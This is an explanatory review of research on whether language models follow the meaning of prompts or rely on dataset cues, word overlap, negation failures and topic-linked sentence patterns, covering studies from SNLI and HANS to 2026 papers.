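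One problem defined AB as A + B, and the models had to simplify AB + A′B. In ordinary Boolean algebra, AB means "A and B", + means "or", and A′ means "not A". The expression then simplifies to B, because B is required whether A is true or not. Under the new definition, the expression becomes (A + B) + (A′ + B), which is always true because either A or A′ must be true. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, which is correct only under the ordinary definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the new definition.

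| Model | All 30 problems | Problems with a new definition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.0% | 71.4% |

The error rates on redefined terms were 14.3% for Claude and GPT and 28.6% for Gemini. These percentages are consistent with a set of only seven problems, with one mistake each for Claude and GPT and two for Gemini, so they are weak evidence of how often the models ignore definitions in general. The paper's figures are also inconsistent in places. For example, its list of failures includes eight wrong answers from Gemini, but a score of 80% on 30 problems means six.

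The prompt given to Claude stated that a NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves. Claude rejected the statement and used the standard definition. Thota and colleagues counted this as a failure to follow the prompt, but it could also be read as correcting an error, as a tutor would rightly do if a student wrote the same sentence in homework. A fair test has to make clear that the new definition is deliberate.

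The answer to the AB problem is harder to excuse, because the prompt presented the change as a definition and the models ignored it without saying so. So recent models can still fall back on a familiar meaning when a prompt overrides it, although the high scores on the other redefined terms show that they do not always do this.

### An invented language

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, went further by inventing languages in which almost every correct answer looks bizarre. They were testing a strong version of the parrot claim, that superficial patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur together, can explain everything a model does. If so, a model should fail when a prompt's meaning calls for an output that those patterns make improbable.

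They tested GPT-4o (which their table of models lists as GPT-4), Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 32B, and Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode on and off. They counted the two Qwen modes as separate models, for a total of five. Llama had only been pre-trained. For each rule, they collected 50 separate outputs from every model, usually with three wordings of the prompt. None of the models is newer than April 2025, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

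One prompt describes a language written in digits and punctuation, and asks for a translation of "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." The first sentence works as follows:

| English | Rules in the prompt | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Her | 3 is a pronoun, 5 makes it female, 4 makes it possessive | 354 |
| mother's | 7 is a male parent, 5 makes it female, 6 makes it possessive | 756 |
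| cat | 8 is "cat" | 8 |
| was happy | 9 is "to be", 5 marks the past tense, ! marks a positive emotion | 95! |

A zero replaces each space and a dash ends each sentence, so the full answer is 354075608095!-3408607095#-. The prompt spells out the names of the digits and punctuation marks, so a model cannot get the answer by copying symbols from it. The digit 5 has two uses, and the prompt includes no sample translation.

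Only Qwen with reasoning did well. Zimmerman and colleagues scored each output from 0 to 1 by how many short sequences of characters it shared with the answer. Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 and sometimes produced the exact answer. GPT-4o was next best with a median of 0.06, and OLMo and Llama both had medians of 0. GPT-4o and Qwen without reasoning still did better than random strings.

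All five models beat random strings on another translation task, which used letters. The verb ending "-qw" means the past in one language and the future in the other, so copying the ending changes the meaning. But the correct answer contains pieces of the prompt, including the name Mary and most of a verb. A model could beat a random string just by copying these pieces, so exact matches are much better evidence.

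Two other sets of prompts asked for stories. In one, Zimmerman and colleagues listed pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as QX and VJ. Some prompts told the model to write in a language built from these pairs, while others mentioned such a language but asked for a story in English. If seeing the pairs were enough to make a model repeat them, both prompts should have had the same effect. GPT-4o's median share of rare pairs was 56.6% when told to write in the language and 0.2% when the prompt only mentioned it. The shares were 70.7% and 0.6% for OLMo, and 62.9% and 2.1% for Qwen with reasoning. Llama's outputs did not differ reliably between the two prompts.

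In the remaining stories, each clause needed a second, irrelevant verb ending in "-qw". When also told that this verb should feel random, all the models chose less closely related verbs. But they often broke other parts of the rule. GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", which adds an irrelevant verb but puts the ending on the wrong one.

Zimmerman and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof that at least some models can form abstractions from the meaning of a prompt and use them to produce an answer, even though the models often fail. They do not claim that the models understand as people do, or that the experiments demonstrate reasoning. They also point out that when a model fails, its outputs cannot show whether it misunderstood the rule or understood it but could not produce such strange text.

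### What an improbable answer rules out

A string such as 354075608095!- is extremely improbable as ordinary text. But a language model predicts the text that follows a prompt, and after a page of rules that lead to this string, it may be the most probable continuation. The important question is how a model could work out that probability.

Zimmerman and colleagues tested whether models could produce the answers from memory or from simple word sequences. They searched eight large collections of training text and found neither the answers nor the distinctive parts of the prompts. They also used a program that predicts the next token from earlier occurrences of the same sequence. With one shortened prompt, it predicted a token that formed part of the answer, but it never predicted the first three characters of the correct continuation. These checks cannot rule out that a model with secret training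 data had seen the answers or prompts, and in a pilot test ChatGPT appeared to recall a piece of one rule weeks later. Still, memorised answers and simple word sequences are very unlikely to explain Qwen's exact matches.

A more abstract pattern could explain these findings. Models are trained on many texts that state a rule and then apply it, including grammar exercises, code books and puzzles. Qwen may have learned a general routine of entering each definition in a table, looking up each word, and joining the results. Zimmerman and colleagues accept this possibility, writing that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, nobody can argue that the models' training data contained no comparable one.

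But that routine needs more than the definitions in the prompt. The digit language has codes for a male parent, a female parent and positive emotion, but the sentences contain "father", "mother" and "happy". To translate them, the model must connect "mother" with a female parent and "happy" with positive emotion. It must also determine which of the two uses of 5 applies. Piantadosi and Hill would count such connections as part of what the words mean. Bender and Koller could reply that these connections are still relations between expressions, and that a model could get every digit right without knowing what a cat is.

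Adapting to new labels also has a statistical explanation that is far from shallow. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) treats it as consistent with Bayesian learning, in which a learner starts with expectations and revises them as evidence arrives. Suppose pre-training has left a model expecting a good review to carry the label "positive", as firmly as if it had seen nine good reviews labelled "positive" and one labelled "negative". It then sees n good reviews in the prompt, all labelled "negative". Its new expectation is

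P("negative" | good review) = (1 + n) / (10 + n)

This rises from 10% with no examples to 65% after 16. The calculation is entirely statistical, yet it makes the model follow the prompt even when it contradicts the model's earlier expectations. It also assumes that the model can already recognise a good review, which is one of the abilities in dispute.

A model could use a definition correctly and still be "pattern matching" in this broad sense, so no success at such tasks could be evidence against pattern matching. A narrower explanation, that GPT-5.2 Pro answered B because it associates AB + A′B with the textbook result, can be tested. If that explanation is right, the model should do better when the same problem replaces AB with an unfamiliar symbol. Thota and colleagues did not report that comparison.

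## Correct answers that rest on cues in the test data

A model may follow an instruction and still base its answers on something other than the meaning of the test sentences. The best-documented cases come from large natural language inference (NLI) datasets of the 2010s, in which an item's wording often revealed its label.

### How a dataset acquires cues

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. To create them, online workers read the caption of a photo, which served as the premise, and wrote three hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption (labelled "entailment"), one possibly true ("neutral") and one definitely not true ("contradiction"). A later dataset, MultiNLI (MNLI), used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources.

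In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) argue that workers found quick ways to write these sentences. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. To contradict it, a worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Denying something is an easy way to contradict a caption, so negative words became more common in contradictions than in other hypotheses. A model can therefore often identify contradictions in this data by looking for negative words, even though a hypothesis with a negative word can also follow from the caption, as "The woman is not alone" does here.

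Workers' other habits also left cues. They often contradicted a picture of people doing something by writing that the people were sleeping. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For entailments, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", and for neutral hypotheses they often added a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged both habits, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors" for entailment and into puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral.

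Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strongly a word w points to a label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

The three labels are about equally common in SNLI, so an uninformative word would score about 0.33 for each. "Sleeping" scored 0.88 for contradiction, and "Nobody" scored 1.00 because all 52 of its occurrences were in contradictions. Each word gives away only a small part of the dataset, but together they cover a lot of it. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were still the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that saw only hypotheses.

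*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar cues when language models, rather than human workers, write the items. Classifiers trained on one model's items did much better on another model's items than on SNLI, so different models may produce similar cues.

### Answering without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, while always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. Poliak and colleagues did the same with a neural network on ten datasets. On six, it clearly beat the most common label, scoring 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI.

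The causes of these scores vary between datasets. In one of the ten, the classifier could use general knowledge to accept "Experts were sentient" and reject "The campaign was sentient". In another, many of the false hypotheses were ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations", because the dataset's makers had produced them by swapping single words.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their classifier got right without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They tested three of the best NLI models of the time, all of which saw both sentences. The strongest scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on cues. However, 72.7% is more than twice the score expected from guessing, and some of the hard items may be hard for reasons unrelated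 to these cues.

Removing the easy items from the data doesn't fix the problem either. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a cue that a hypothesis is neutral or entailed. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing cues across the labels instead. Checking for such cues has become part of building a test. For example, *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) describes a new Hebrew NLI dataset that was validated in four steps, one of which was running a hypothesis-only classifier on it.

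A model that sees both the premise and the hypothesis can still rely on cues in the hypothesis, though unlike a hypothesis-only classifier, it doesn't have to. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether such a model does. They took SNLI items that a simple model had solved, probably through cues, and rewrote the premise to change the correct label. In one item, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, a girl walks an ox in a lush green field, so the hypothesis is a contradiction. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. Because the hypothesis is unchanged, a model that uses only cues in it would still give the old answer.

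RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change, although it was trained on the original data, which contained the cues. It scored only 42% on the sixth kind, from neutral to entailment. A model that counted words and short phrases scored 16% across these SNLI items. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning sign that a model might be ignoring the premise, but does not prove that it is.

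In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) tested whether models use the premise by replacing it with one from another item. The swap nearly always makes "neutral" the right answer, so they counted how often the model dropped its earlier "entailment" or "contradiction". They didn't just delete the premise because a missing premise is unlike anything the model saw in training, and its answer may only reflect how it handles strange input. Reliance on cues varied between datasets. GPT-3 became less sensitive to the swapped part as the number of examples in the prompt grew, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test improved.

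### Word overlap

Some cues depend on both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models answer "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. That answer is often correct in MNLI. Its training data contain 2,419 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and the premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of them. About half of the other 261 have a negation in the premise, so a model could handle those with a separate rule about negation and keep the rule about overlap.

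McCoy and colleagues built a diagnostic test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three versions of this shortcut:

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
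| The hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The test set has ten sentence patterns for each version of the shortcut and 1,000 items generated from each pattern, for 30,000 in total. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the items and the wrong answer for the rest.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" reports results for BERT and three older models trained on MNLI. All four did well on MNLI's own test, where BERT scored about 84%. On HANS, the paper's new test set, they were nearly always right when the premise entailed the hypothesis, but mostly scored below 10% when it did not. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the models were consistently applying a rule that gives the wrong answer, rather than just being confused by unfamiliar sentences. BERT scored 0% on items that swapped subject and object, such as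 "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

The items were also harder than usual for people. Workers on Mechanical Turk averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers scored about the same whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes probably didn't come from the shortcut.

BERT may have had the information it needed. An earlier study cited by McCoy and colleagues found that it was good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. But training on MNLI did little to make it use this information when judging implication. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. This could partly be memorisation of the patterns, so they also tested BERT on patterns left out of training. It handled some of these well,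 but scored 0% on passive sentences whose hypotheses followed from them, probably because the hypothesis did not follow in any of the passive examples it had trained on.

BERT still fails HANS when trained in the standard way. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 52.4% overall and between 1.4% and 9.5% on the three groups of items where the shortcut fails.

### A near-human score that fell to chance

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) were surprised by how well BERT did on a test of arguments. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the model has to choose which of two further statements connects them. One item claims that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The right statement is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google". Answering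 properly requires knowledge of search engines and monopolies that the item does not supply. BERT's best run scored 77% on the test, compared with about 80% for people without training in the task.

Niven and Kao looked for words that gave the answer away. They measured a cue's coverage, the share of items in which it appears in only one of the two statements, and its productivity, how often that statement is the right one. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61%. Someone who always picked the statement with "not", and guessed on the remaining items, would expect to score

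0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 0.57

or 57%. "Not" was the strongest single cue, but it could not account for BERT's score by itself, especially as its productivity on the test items was only 52%. BERT must have used other cues too. When Niven and Kao trained it on the connecting statements alone, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%.

They then balanced the cues by adding a copy of each item with the opposite claim, which reversed the right answer. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right statement becomes "all other search engines redirect to Google." The two statements are the same in both versions, so a model that uses only the statements must choose the same one each time and gets exactly one of the two versions right. On the balanced test, BERT averaged 50%, and its best run scored 53%.

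Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That conclusion is reasonable for BERT as they trained it, on only 1,210 examples. The balanced test supports it much better than the 71% score does, because that score came from a separately trained model that could use only cues.

### The same shortcut in prompted models

BERT had learned these tasks from large labelled datasets or, in the argument test, from a small one full of cues. Prompting needs far fewer labelled examples, so it might give models less chance to pick up a dataset's cues. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, tested this with a large version of RoBERTa. Their prompt had a blank between the premise and the hypothesis, and the model filled the blank with "yes", "maybe" or "no". They trained the model on 16 MNLI examples per label.

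On HANS, this model scored 98.7% where word overlap gave the right answer and 7.4% where it did not. It correctly answered that "The president was advised by the doctor" entails "The doctor advised the president," but it gave the same answer for "The president advised the doctor." Shuffling the words lowered accuracy only from 99.0% to 92.3% on items where the premise entailed the hypothesis and contained all its words. Since 48 examples are very few to learn a shortcut from, some of the tendency to treat similar sentences as equivalent may have come from pre-training.

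The result did not hold for every cue. In COPA, a test where the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, some items have cues in the answer options alone. After 16 training examples, RoBERTa scored about 77% both on items with such cues and on items without them. A gap appeared only with more training, and after 100 examples the scores were 84.6% with cues and 80.0% without.

Larger models have since done much better on HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 82% with no examples in the prompt, compared with 52% for BERT after training on MNLI. BERT had answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the items. GPT-4o had far less of this bias, though it still scored below its 91% on MNLI. But a higher HANS score doesn't always indicate better understanding. Adding a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score to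 87% on HANS but lowered it to 75% on MNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, so the model more often answered that the hypothesis didn't follow, which is correct on half the HANS items.

Other large models of that period also had some of the old tendencies. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Gemini-Pro's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 47.2% on items in which the hypothesis was a complete clause of the premise. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 15 to 35% on items designed to test reliance on negation.

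### Sentences with the nouns removed

Researchers also look for cues by destroying the meaning of test items and checking whether the model still gets them right. Without its nouns, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" becomes "A is not taking for any of her." Nobody can tell what the sentence is about, but a model can still use "not" as a cue. Around 2021, several groups found that models such as BERT and RoBERTa kept much of their accuracy when whole classes of words were removed or the words were shuffled. Many of these items were difficult or impossible for people to answer.

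In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated these experiments in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* with eight large language models, from GPT-4o (2024) to the much newer Grok 4.7. They also tested RoBERTa and similar models that they had trained on the tasks. They used MNLI and a harder dataset, ANLI, which has fewer easy cues because its makers asked people to write hypotheses that would fool strong models.

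A raw score can mislead here, because a model that starts at 90% has further to fall than one that starts at 60%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore calculated the share of its above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on normal sentences, s_pert is the score on altered ones, and c is the score expected from guessing. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on normal MNLI items and 72.8% without nouns. With three labels, guessing gives 33.3%, so

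R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72

An R of 100 would mean that removing the nouns cost nothing, and an R of 0 that the model fell to chance.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also had to correct for some models giving the same answer almost every time when sentences were damaged. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer to 87% of the MNLI items, compared with 52% normally. Its R would be only 22 if calculated from raw accuracy. To remove a constant preference for one answer, they subtracted each answer's average score across all items before picking the highest. This raised DeepSeek's R to 49. They made this correction for every large model except Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, which didn't provide answer scores.

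| Model | MNLI: normal accuracy | MNLI: R without nouns | ANLI: normal accuracy | ANLI: R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
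| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

Without nouns, every model that answered directly retained much more on MNLI (36 to 72%) than on ANLI (14 to 29%). Size made little difference. The two OLMo models, which learned from the same data, retained similar shares, although the larger one did 10 points better on normal ANLI items. When the words were shuffled instead, the six large models with answer scores also retained more on MNLI (32 to 52%) than on ANLI (2 to 26%).

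Grok 4.7, which always reasons before answering, was the exception. It retained nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). This might mean that reasoning models depend less on MNLI's cues, but the evidence comes from only one model, tested on 400 items per task without the correction for answer bias. With so few items, its accuracy without nouns could easily be off by 5 points, which would change R on MNLI by 13. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis themselves advise caution about this result.

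### Memorised items or shortcuts

MNLI has been on the web for years, so the large models might have recognised its items even without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made three checks for this kind of contamination:

- **Guessing a missing word.** They hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. When the word did not appear elsewhere in the item, the model was right 29% of the time on MNLI and 27 to 34% of the time on ANLI. It showed no special familiarity with MNLI.
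- **Probability of rare words.** A model that has seen a text before should give its least predictable words unusually high probabilities. For the larger OLMo model, the highest values were on two parts of ANLI whose premises come from Wikipedia. Qwen did not show this pattern.
- **Exact matches.** OLMo's developers publish their pre-training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search an earlier version of it for sequences of 13 words. They found 21% of the MNLI premises, but more than 70% of the premises in those same two parts of ANLI. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared.

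If seeing test text in training made models robust, they should have done better without nouns on ANLI, since more of its text was in the training data. Items whose premises appeared in that data should also have been more robust than the others. Only seven of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, against about four expected by chance, and the seven went in both directions. The search could not detect paraphrased copies, and the other companies' training data are secret, so the checks don't completely rule out memorisation.

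The shortcut explanation instead predicts that items a hypothesis-only classifier can solve should be less affected than other items when nouns are removed, but should lose this advantage when words like "not" are removed. Both predictions held for Qwen and the two OLMo models. Without nouns, the solvable items lost 7.5 points less than the rest for the larger OLMo model. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only the nouns and verbs, the solvable items lost more than the rest in all three models. But the other five models did not show this pattern consistently on MNLI, and GPT-4o showed the opposite when nouns were removed.

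Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new items that no model could have memorised. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write the hypotheses. The models wrote some hypotheses from MNLI's instructions and examples, and others from instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the items on which everyone agreed with the intended label. This left 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 without its cues, along with 52 pairs from revisions of Wikipedia articles. Negation appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones.

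When the nouns were removed, all eight large models retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37 to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested retained less on the MNLI-style items (42 to 59%) than on the cue-free ones (62 to 74%). Memorisation cannot explain either result, but the reversal would be expected if the advantage on MNLI-style items came from small words such as "not".

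The new set has weaknesses. Most items had only one volunteer label, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, so the two groups differed in more than their cues. The gap without nouns was small for some models, such as 4 points for DeepSeek. A general difference in difficulty explains the reversal less well, because it would favour the same group both times.

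Robustness can have other causes. On a set of biomedical yes/no questions, five models retained 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passages. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the models had probably already learned much of the biomedicine.

### Weak tests and capable models

When nothing was removed from the cue-free items, the eight models scored between 93% and 98%. They could judge implication without the usual cues, even though they used such cues when the nouns were gone. This result goes against Bender and her co-authors' expectation, based on models of BERT's time, that scores will collapse once researchers remove the cues. However, the items were fairly easy, and they were free only of the known cues. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI still scored 41.9% on these items, somewhat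 above chance.

Removing the nouns shows that the remaining words are enough for many right answers on MNLI, but not how a model answers when it has the whole sentence. After seeing enough examples, a person might also guess "contradiction" for "A is not taking for any of her", and would still read complete sentences normally. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding".

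Diagnostic tests such as HANS and the balanced argument test give better evidence that a model relies on a cue, and BERT failed both. GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS, so it cannot be relying on word overlap alone, though overlap may still affect some of its answers. Other possible cues, such as grammatical patterns that go with particular topics, need separate tests.

A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question may be doing more than using a shortcut. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from multiple-choice exams. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 samples of written reasoning from three of the models. Some of it was shallow, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number,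 but the models often tried to work out the missing question. When they did this on the science questions, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time if their answer was right and 9% if it was wrong. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and some of the questions may have been in the training data.

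*BenchMarker* (2026), a tool for finding flawed exam questions, applies this distinction. In one of its examples, the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that sees only these options might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. The tool reports a shortcut only if models can pick the right option without seeing the question and cannot work out what the question was.

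Balepur and colleagues also repaired a flawed test question about which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini again looked for the odd one out and chose the glass bottle.

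## When associations and sentence patterns outweigh meaning

The cues in the NLI datasets came from the way people wrote the test items, so researchers could remove many of them by writing better items. Other regularities are part of ordinary language and life, such as "fly" often appearing near "birds", or people usually walking to places nearby. A model that has learned these associations will often be right, but it will make mistakes when an association conflicts with the meaning of a prompt and the model follows the association.

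### Birds can and birds cannot

Negation is a simple test of whether associations outweigh meaning, because one short word reverses a claim and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave sentences with a missing word to five models, including two sizes of BERT. The larger BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability after "cannot". It also completed "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog".

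Kassner and Schütze then added a negation to tens of thousands of factual sentences and counted how often each model's top word stayed the same. For the larger BERT model, it stayed the same in 0.3% to 54% of sentences, depending on the kind of fact. For ELMo, an older model, the figure reached 89%. A low percentage doesn't always mean the model handled the negation well. The 0.3% was for birth dates, where the models often produced nonsense because people rarely write about when someone was not born.

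A single distracting word could also change the answer. When the prompt was "Talk? Birds can", BERT answered "talk". Kassner and Schütze took facts that BERT had completed correctly and put a plausible wrong answer in front of each one. BERT then got more than half of them wrong in seven of the eight groups of facts. Random words caused fewer errors. BERT seemed to choose words associated with others in the prompt, with little regard for what the sentence claimed.

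However, these models had to supply some word, and "Birds cannot" has no single natural ending. BERT could also learn negation when the training required it. Kassner and Schütze trained a new copy on artificial sentences, half of them negated. It completed only about 20% of unseen sentences correctly after pre-training alone, but once it was trained further to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every unseen one correctly.

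### Why larger models did worse

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, tested much larger models, including GPT-3, on nine tasks. Each task had an ordinary prompt and one that asked for the opposite, such as "Complete the sentence with an inappropriate ending". Larger models usually do better on language tasks, but they did worse than smaller ones on the reversed prompts.

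The average of the two scores shows why. It stayed near 50% at every model size, as it would if the models ignored the reversal. A small model that picks the sensible ending 70% of the time, whatever the prompt asks for, would score 70% on the ordinary prompts and 30% on the reversed ones. A larger model that picks it 90% of the time would score 90% and 10%. Both average 50%. The larger models had become better at the ordinary task and kept doing it whatever the prompt asked for, so their lower scores on the reversed prompts did not mean they had become worse at negation. The smaller Qwen3.5 models did much the same when they chose right answers after being told to choose wrong ones.

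Jang and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to three 13-year-olds, who scored on average 31.3 percentage points higher than the models did with the best method for improving them. Training small models on reversed prompts raised their scores on those prompts but lowered them on ordinary prompts by about as much, so the average stayed close to 50%.

*Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) reports that performance on negated questions can fall as models grow and then rise again, and that better training and prompting also help. In its review of earlier work, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that instruction tuning has eased the problem. But in the paper's own tests, accuracy differed greatly between negation with a prefix, as in "unlikely", and negation with the word "not". The content was the same in both forms, so the models were not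 relying only on meaning.

### Negation in 2026

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions from six datasets and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", so any other city would be a good answer. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, so ignorance of the facts could not explain the errors.

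The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of these cases, with Llama 3.1 8B the worst. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Larger versions of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, now did better than smaller ones. The smallest repeated its answer in 61% of cases, the middle one in 53% and the largest in 37%.

When the models did change their answer, they nearly always gave the right kind of answer, such as another city. They repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. They also tended to give the same substitute, such as "Paris" for capitals, and were especially likely to fail when that substitute was the answer they had to avoid.

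A person who read "What is not the capital of Spain?" might take the "not" for a typing error and answer "Madrid". A similar reading by the models could explain some of the repeated answers, but it doesn't explain so well why a model would reject the original answer for one country and repeat it for the next. People seldom ask such questions, so the rates do not show how often models misread "not" in normal use. Yoon and colleagues also did not test the most capable current models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

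### Sentence patterns tied to topics

A model may also associate a topic with the grammar of a sentence. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues studied this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), using sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?", for example, is an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If many questions about countries have this pattern, a model might learn to answer the pattern with a country. Shaib and colleagues report that a model they trained answered "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but makes no sense.

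They used five variants of each prompt to separate the effects of grammar and meaning:

| Variant | Example | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | The original wording |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Pattern and meaning |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Pattern only, with a word of contrary meaning |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Pattern only, with random words |
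| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Meaning only |

A model might answer "France" to a nonsense question simply because it produces "France" whenever it sees "Paris". To check this, Shaib and colleagues also asked about each fact using a sentence pattern from another topic. A model that only links the two names should still answer correctly, while one that relies on the pattern should do worse.

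In their main experiment, they further trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 sentences in which each kind of fact always had the same pattern. Sentences about countries, for instance, said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, while sentences about artistic genres used a different pattern. The table shows the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models, first with the usual pattern for the topic and then with a pattern from another topic.

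| Variant | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonym | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonym | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

When a prompt used a sentence pattern from another topic, accuracy on the exact wording fell by 41 to 54 points, with the largest drop in the largest model. With the usual pattern, replacing words with antonyms made almost no difference, but replacing them with random words made a big one. The models gave the expected answer to at most 24% of the nonsense prompts, so the answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical.

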